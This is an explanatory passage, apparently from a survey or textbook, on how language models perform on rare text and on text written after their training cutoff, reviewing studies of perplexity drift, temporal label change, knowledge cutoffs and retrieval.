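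The reply is strong for common kinds of text, and extending coverage can take relatively little training. When Kim and colleagues continued training a 30-billion-parameter model on web documents chosen to match a target, it reached 48.8% on a hard multiple-choice exam after 200 billion tokens, compared with 48.6% after about 2 trillion tokens of the standard mixture. Search can also add coverage while a model is in use. When Kandpal and colleagues attached a simple keyword search of Wikipedia to their models, accuracy rose most on questions about rare facts.

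It works less well for anyone whose text is rare on the web, such as the records of a small hospital or posts in a minority dialect. Choosing a different model may not help them much. Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five corpora, and the rankings from any two corpora correlated strongly (0.87 to 0.97). *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* (2025) notes that the major model families train on similar mixtures of web text, code and curated text. Models whose training data lacks the same kinds of text will tend to pass the same benchmarks and fail on the same unfamiliar text.

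Benchmark scores are also a poor guide to accuracy on text outside the pretraining data when that data covers the benchmark's own text. A small gap between SST-2 and IMDb gives a hospital some reason to expect a small gap on its own records if the model achieved it through transfer. But if the gap is small because the web is full of film reviews, the result has no bearing on hospital records, and the hospital would have to label a sample of them to measure the model's accuracy.

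## Text written after the training period

A pretraining corpus cannot contain test items written after its collection ended, so memorizing the test cannot explain a small drop in accuracy on them. The drop may still be small because the training data covered similar text. Next month's news, for example, will mostly use the same vocabulary and sentence patterns as last year's.

Facts are among the things that change over time, so the right answer to "Who is the prime minister of Canada?" depends on when someone asks. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) divides wrong answers to such questions into stale recall, where the model names someone who held the office during its training period, and confabulation, where it names someone who never held it. Only stale recall results from the passage of time.

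Words and topics change over time, as when "Novichok" entered the news after a poisoning in 2018. The correct label for a text can also change. A politician's tweet attacking "the president" probably came from a Republican in 2015, when Barack Obama was in office, and from a Democrat in 2019, when Donald Trump was. Medical verdicts change as new trials appear. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) describes earlier tests in which eight large models did much worse on medical questions that needed an up-to-date verdict, and often gave the outdated one.

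Developers usually state a training cutoff, the date at which a model's training text ends. *LLMLagBench* (2025) asked models about dated news events and found that one model can have several partial cutoffs, because different phases of training add different knowledge. The measured cutoffs differed by months, and sometimes years, from those that developers stated or that the models gave when asked. A test that relies on the stated date may therefore include text the model was trained on.

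### Perplexity and distance in time

Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, measured the effect of time on language models before any fine-tuning. They used perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text. If the text has *N* words and the model gives the *i*-th word a probability *p*<sub>i</sub>, based on the words before it, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) Σ<sub>i</sub> ln *p*<sub>i</sub> )

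A model that gave every correct word a probability of 5% would have a perplexity of 20, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

The test set had 1,000 documents for each month of 2018 and 2019. A transformer with 287 million parameters was trained only on text from before October 2017. A control model of the same size was trained on the same amount of text, but some of it came from 2018 and 2019 (excluding the test documents). Comparing the two models on the same month controls for differences in difficulty between months, just as the target drop does between domains.

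| Corpus | Share of the control's training text from 2018–2019 | Perplexity, control | Perplexity, older text only | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, 2007–2019 | 6.3% | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% |
| Larger news collection, 1969–2019 | 34.8% | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% |
| Scientific abstracts, 1986–2019 | 14.5% | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% |

The increases are modest. On the first corpus, the typical probability of the correct next word fell from 4.7% to 4.5%. The increase was larger on the second corpus, but its control model was trained on far more text from the test period, so the difference does not show that the second corpus's language changed faster.

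The older model's disadvantage grew month by month through 2018 and 2019. It also grew as Lazaridou and colleagues moved the end of the training period back in steps, as far as September 2012. They found the same pattern in German news.

Perplexity rose fastest on proper nouns and numbers, and faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle topics. Common nouns contributed most to the overall rise because they are the most frequent kind of word. Lazaridou and colleagues also picked out 287 words, such as "Ardern" (New Zealand's prime minister from late 2017), that were frequent in the test text but rare or absent in the older training text. The model's perplexity on these words was 110, about five times its overall perplexity.

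That average combines very different cases. The first time one of these words appeared in an article, perplexity was 695. The second time, it was 76 if the first mention was still in the text the model could use, and 2,719 if it was not. A transformer can copy a word from earlier in its input, so it can predict a repeat of "Novichok" without having been trained on the word.

Lazaridou and colleagues then trained a larger model, with 448 million parameters, on the older text. Its perplexity was 5.5% lower than the smaller model's but rose with time at about the same rate, with no statistically significant difference between the slopes. By late 2019, the smaller control model, trained on recent text, predicted new articles better than the larger model. The larger model was only about 1.6 times the size of the smaller one, so this comparison is weak evidence about models a thousand times larger,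 although a more recent test on code, described below, had a similar result.

Continuing to train the older model on each test article after scoring it cut its perplexity on the emerging words from 110 to 66, but lowered its overall perplexity only from 22.45 to 22.17. The updated model became worse at predicting articles from before 2018.

### Old labels and old models

Perplexity is a poor predictor of how well a classifier will perform. Two studies of classifiers seem to disagree about how much performance falls over time. Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, found that a model trained on old data can lose 40 points of F1 over five years. Agarwal and Nenkova (2021), in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, found that pretrained models often do not deteriorate at all.

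Luu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on labelled data from one period and tested it on several. The table shows four of their eight tasks. They scored the summaries by overlap with a reference summary and the other tasks by F1.

| Task | Periods | Early labels, early test | Early labels, late test | Late labels, late test | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party of a politician who wrote a tweet | 2015, 2020 | 91.4 | 48.4 | 78.0 | 43.0 | 29.6 |
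| Publisher of a news article | 2009–10, 2015–16 | 94.1 | 52.4 | 88.2 | 41.7 | 35.8 |
| News summaries | 2009–10, 2015–16 | 36.4 | 29.0 | 31.8 | 7.4 | 2.8 |
| Star rating of a restaurant review | 2013 or 2014, 2019 | 58.6 | 58.3 | 58.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

The loss in accuracy depends more on the task than on the medium. On another Twitter task, deciding whether a name belongs to a person, place or organisation, models lost about 1 point for each year between training and test data. On the politicians' tweets they lost 7.7 points a year, partly because the balance of labels changed. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and the reverse was true by 2020. Accuracy also fell on older tweets, and a model trained on labelled tweets from 2020 scored only 45.8 on tweets from 2015.

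Agarwal and Nenkova chose four tasks whose correct labels do not depend on the date: finding names in tweets, restoring capital letters in newspaper text, judging the sentiment of Amazon reviews and sorting newspaper articles by section. They trained a model on data from the earliest period, tested it on each later period and compared it with a model trained on more recent labels.

| Task | RoBERTa, early labels: next period to last | RoBERTa, recent labels: last period | LSTM without pretraining, early labels: next period to last | LSTM, recent labels: last period |
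|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names in tweets | 67.5 to 77.8 | 80.0 | 21.8 to 10.1 | 23.9 |
| Capital letters | 97.5 to 94.4 | 95.6 | 89.0 to 86.0 | 88.2 |
| Sentiment of Amazon reviews | 69.9 to 73.9 | 78.9 | 41.6 to 37.7 | 59.7 |
| Newspaper section | 84.2 to 78.2 | 86.6 | 59.7 to 48.0 | 68.6 |

RoBERTa's scores on reviews and tweets rose over time, which is the evidence that pretrained models need not deteriorate, but the 2019 tweets were easier. Every version of RoBERTa gained about 10 points between the 2018 and 2019 tweets, whatever year its labels came from. On the reviews, RoBERTa trained on recent labels still scored 5.0 points higher than RoBERTa trained on old ones. This matches the unobserved scenario that Calderon and colleagues describe, in which a rising score hides how much better the model could be.

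The two studies therefore seem to conflict mostly because they held different things fixed. Luu and colleagues fixed the test text and varied the age of the labels. Agarwal and Nenkova's main comparison fixed the model and varied the test text, so differences in difficulty between test texts counted as gains or losses over time. When they fixed the test text instead, newer labels nearly always helped. Both studies found small losses on reviews and larger ones on sorting newspaper articles by source or section.

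Agarwal and Nenkova's table also shows how much pretraining helped. With old labels, the LSTM lost 22.0 points on the reviews and RoBERTa lost 5.0. RoBERTa's higher accuracy does not explain the difference, since its loss was also smaller on the logit scale (0.28, against 0.90 for the LSTM). However, RoBERTa's pretraining text ran to early 2019 and overlapped with all four datasets, so the test text was newer than the labels but not newer than the pretraining data. Agarwal and Nenkova checked whether this overlap mattered by using older word representations (GloVe and ELMo), whose training text ended before the last reviews. Those models' scores on the reviews also rose over time. This is some evidence that the overlap did not distort the results for reviews, where little changes, but it does not show the same for news.

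Larger models lost less in some of these comparisons. On names in tweets, with old labels, the smallest of three BERT models lost 9.0 points, the middle one 6.5 and the largest 4.5. The loss also shrank on the logit scale, from 0.39 for the smallest to 0.23 for the largest. A larger model may retain more names from pretraining and so depend less on its labelled examples. On newspaper sections, the two BERT sizes tested lost almost the same amount, 12.3 and 11.9 points.

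Further pretraining on recent text did not make up for a lack of recent labels. Luu and colleagues gave GPT-2 extra pretraining on tweets from 2020, then fine-tuned it on labels from 2015. Its score on the 2020 tweets rose from 48.4 to 50.8, compared with 78.0 for fine-tuning on 2020 labels. In a task on scientific abstracts, extra pretraining on recent text raised the score on recent papers from 57.2 to 66.8, but pretraining on abstracts from before 2000 raised it to 66.4. Almost all of the gain therefore came from training on scientific writing, regardless of its date.

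### Accuracy before and after a cutoff

More recent studies test large prompted models on questions about dated events. In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) used language models to write more than 31,000 questions from news articles published between January 2020 and December 2024. One was whether a committee of the US Congress would vote unanimously to advance a bill that could ban TikTok. Such questions test a model's memory of events before its training cutoff and its ability to forecast later ones.

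Averaged over eight models, accuracy on the true/false questions fell from 64.68% at the start of the period to 50.74% at the end. The first and last months are 59 months apart, so the average rate of decay is

(64.68 − 50.74) / 59 ≈ 0.24 points per month, or about 2.8 points per year

As a share of the starting accuracy, the models lost 21.6% over the whole period, which is equivalent to 4.8% a year compounded.

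Neither rate is safe to extrapolate. Another year at 2.8 points would put the average at about 48%, below chance. The average was already low partly because Dai and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers, and two of the models refused often. The rate also wasn't constant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 1.3 points between 2020 and 2021, then 1.8, 3.7 and 10.1 points in the following years. Its decline began well before its stated cutoff of April 2024 and became steeper around it.

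The stronger models lost more on the true/false questions:

| Model | Stated cutoff | 2020 | 2024 | Absolute drop | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 81.2 | 64.3 | 16.9 | 1.90 |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | 69.7 | 56.9 | 12.8 | 1.42 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | March 2023 | 65.1 | 57.0 | 8.1 | 1.23 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | July 2024 | 58.7 | 55.8 | 2.9 | 1.07 |

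Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, also found that more powerful models start with higher accuracy but decline faster on future text and events. In most earlier comparisons, the better model had the smaller absolute drop but the larger error ratio. Here the weakest model, Gemma, did best on both measures, but only because it had little accuracy to lose. It was not far above guessing even on events from 2020, so it can't have remembered many of them. Claude remembered a great deal about 2020 and had no such memory of late 2024, but it was still the most accurate of the four models on the 2024 questions.

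A fairer test of size compares models that share a corpus and a cutoff. *LibEvoBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code for successive versions of software libraries. Scores fell towards the newest versions on tasks affected by version changes and stayed flat on unaffected tasks. Three sizes of Qwen3.5, trained on the same corpus, had curves of almost the same shape, with the larger models scoring higher throughout. This agrees with what Lazaridou and colleagues found for two much smaller models.

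*LibEvoBench* also helps to explain why accuracy falls before the cutoff. Among models whose cutoff fell within the range of library versions, scores dropped by 4.8 points across versions released before the cutoff and by another 8.3 after it. People keep writing about a new library or news event for years. A corpus collected soon afterward contains only the earliest of that writing, so a model may have seen few examples of a library or event from months before its cutoff.

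### When later questions are easier

*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) gives the broadest recent evidence that a model's loss depends on the time between its training text and its test text. The study pretrained separate models of 411 million parameters, each on one year of web text, and tested each on every year. To remove differences in difficulty between years, it subtracted the loss of a model trained on the test year itself. This difference, a target drop measured in loss, grew steadily with the number of years between training and test, and was larger when models trained on older text were tested on newer text than the other way round. Because all the models were the same size, the experiment doesn't show whether larger ones would lose less.

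They then tested 13 instruction-tuned models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on 12 dated sets of questions and classification tasks. They also ran six of the models in a mode that reasons before answering, for a total of 19 systems. Using a system's latest yearly score to predict its score the next year gave an average error of 2.0 points, compared with 3.1 points when using the mean of all its past yearly scores. Scores on these tasks therefore do change over time, but usually only slightly from one year to the next.

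Accuracy does not always fall on newer text. Thomas and colleagues also tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Both were worse at identifying which source a passage cited in more recent scientific papers, but better at answering questions from memory about more recent news. The news questions stopped in 2020, long before the models appeared, so the improvement probably reflects how much the web contains about each year, and perhaps easier questions. The best model can also change over time. On a task of sorting scientific papers by subject, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had the highest average over past years, but a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 in its reasoning mode was ahead in 10 of the 11 years the researchers tried to predict.

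Whether a test detects a decline can depend on the form of its questions. *Test of Time* (2025) had a language model write questions about scientific papers spread over 26 months, and eight leading models did no worse on papers from after their cutoffs. Accuracy did fall after the cutoff when the models had to fill in missing text from the same papers. A decline that earlier work had found on programming problems also disappeared when a language model reworded the problems without changing their solutions. One possible reason is that questions written by a language model tend to be answerable from general knowledge, while filling a gap requires a detail specific to the paper.

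A fall in accuracy after the cutoff could mean that older test items had leaked into the training data, or that the model knew more about the earlier period. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, prove that past scores alone cannot separate leakage, recent knowledge and real skill. Using a known cutoff or a matched set of clean questions as extra evidence, they found no significant leakage at the tested boundaries in five models whose scores had dropped after the cutoff.

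### Lost knowledge and lost skill

A model may fail on text written after its training period because it lacks a fact or because it reads newer language less well. Supplying a document that contains the fact should fix the first problem but not the second, so experiments that do this can be used to distinguish the two causes.

Lazaridou and colleagues asked models to name, from memory, the holders of various government offices in 2019. Accuracy fell substantially as the gap between the end of the pretraining text and 2019 grew beyond a year. They also gave models news articles from 2009 and asked questions about them. A model whose pretraining text ended in 2008 and one whose text ended in 2009 both scored 0.47 F1. One year may be too short a gap to reveal a loss of reading skill, since it did not reduce accuracy in the test from memory either.

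Commercial chatbots can now use search to answer questions about events after their training. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested them on emerging news over 14 days. They answered 88.1% of questions correctly on average, and the best reached about 95%. No model could have trained on each day's news, so the answers must have come mainly from search. In 2022, the best search-based systems scored about 60% on a similar test. Model size predicted accuracy poorly. The smaller Gemini Flash scored slightly higher than Gemini Pro, although GPT-4o-mini scored far below the other models.

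Size helps less with new facts than with old ones when models answer from memory. *OKBench* (2025) tested four families of open models on fresh news questions and on a demanding exam of established knowledge. Larger models did much better than smaller ones on the exam, but their advantage was more limited on the news questions, because a model of any size can't store a fact that wasn't in its training data. *LLMLagBench* found that smaller models were also less likely to decline questions about events after their cutoff, and so more likely to make up an answer.

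The supplied document has to be current. Dai and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 could do worse with retrieved articles than without them when the articles were older than its knowledge. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found a similar effect on BoolQ, whose passages have gone out of date since its release. Models that had learned the newer answer often gave the old one when the passage was in the prompt. Wu and colleagues reported a different effect for edited passages, which no longer matched the version in the model's training corpus.

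Some evidence does point to a loss of reading skill. Dai and colleagues gave their models the article from which each question came. Accuracy rose to around 90%, but for most models it still declined gradually on questions from later years. Dai and colleagues attribute the decline to outdated representations of language, though missing background knowledge seems at least as likely a cause. A model given an article from 2020 can also draw on what it learned about the event in training, while for an article from late 2024 it often has only the article. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations because it has no control model pretrained on more recent text.

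When the correct label for a text changes over time, neither search nor a larger model fixes the error, because the model learned the old rule from its examples. Recent labels help, even in small numbers. Thomas and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to identify the kind of flaw behind a software vulnerability. With the same number of labelled examples, using only the most recent year's instead of a mix from all earlier years raised accuracy on the following year's reports by 2.6 points on average. The recent examples gave higher accuracy at every number of examples they tried and in every year from 2022 to 2025.
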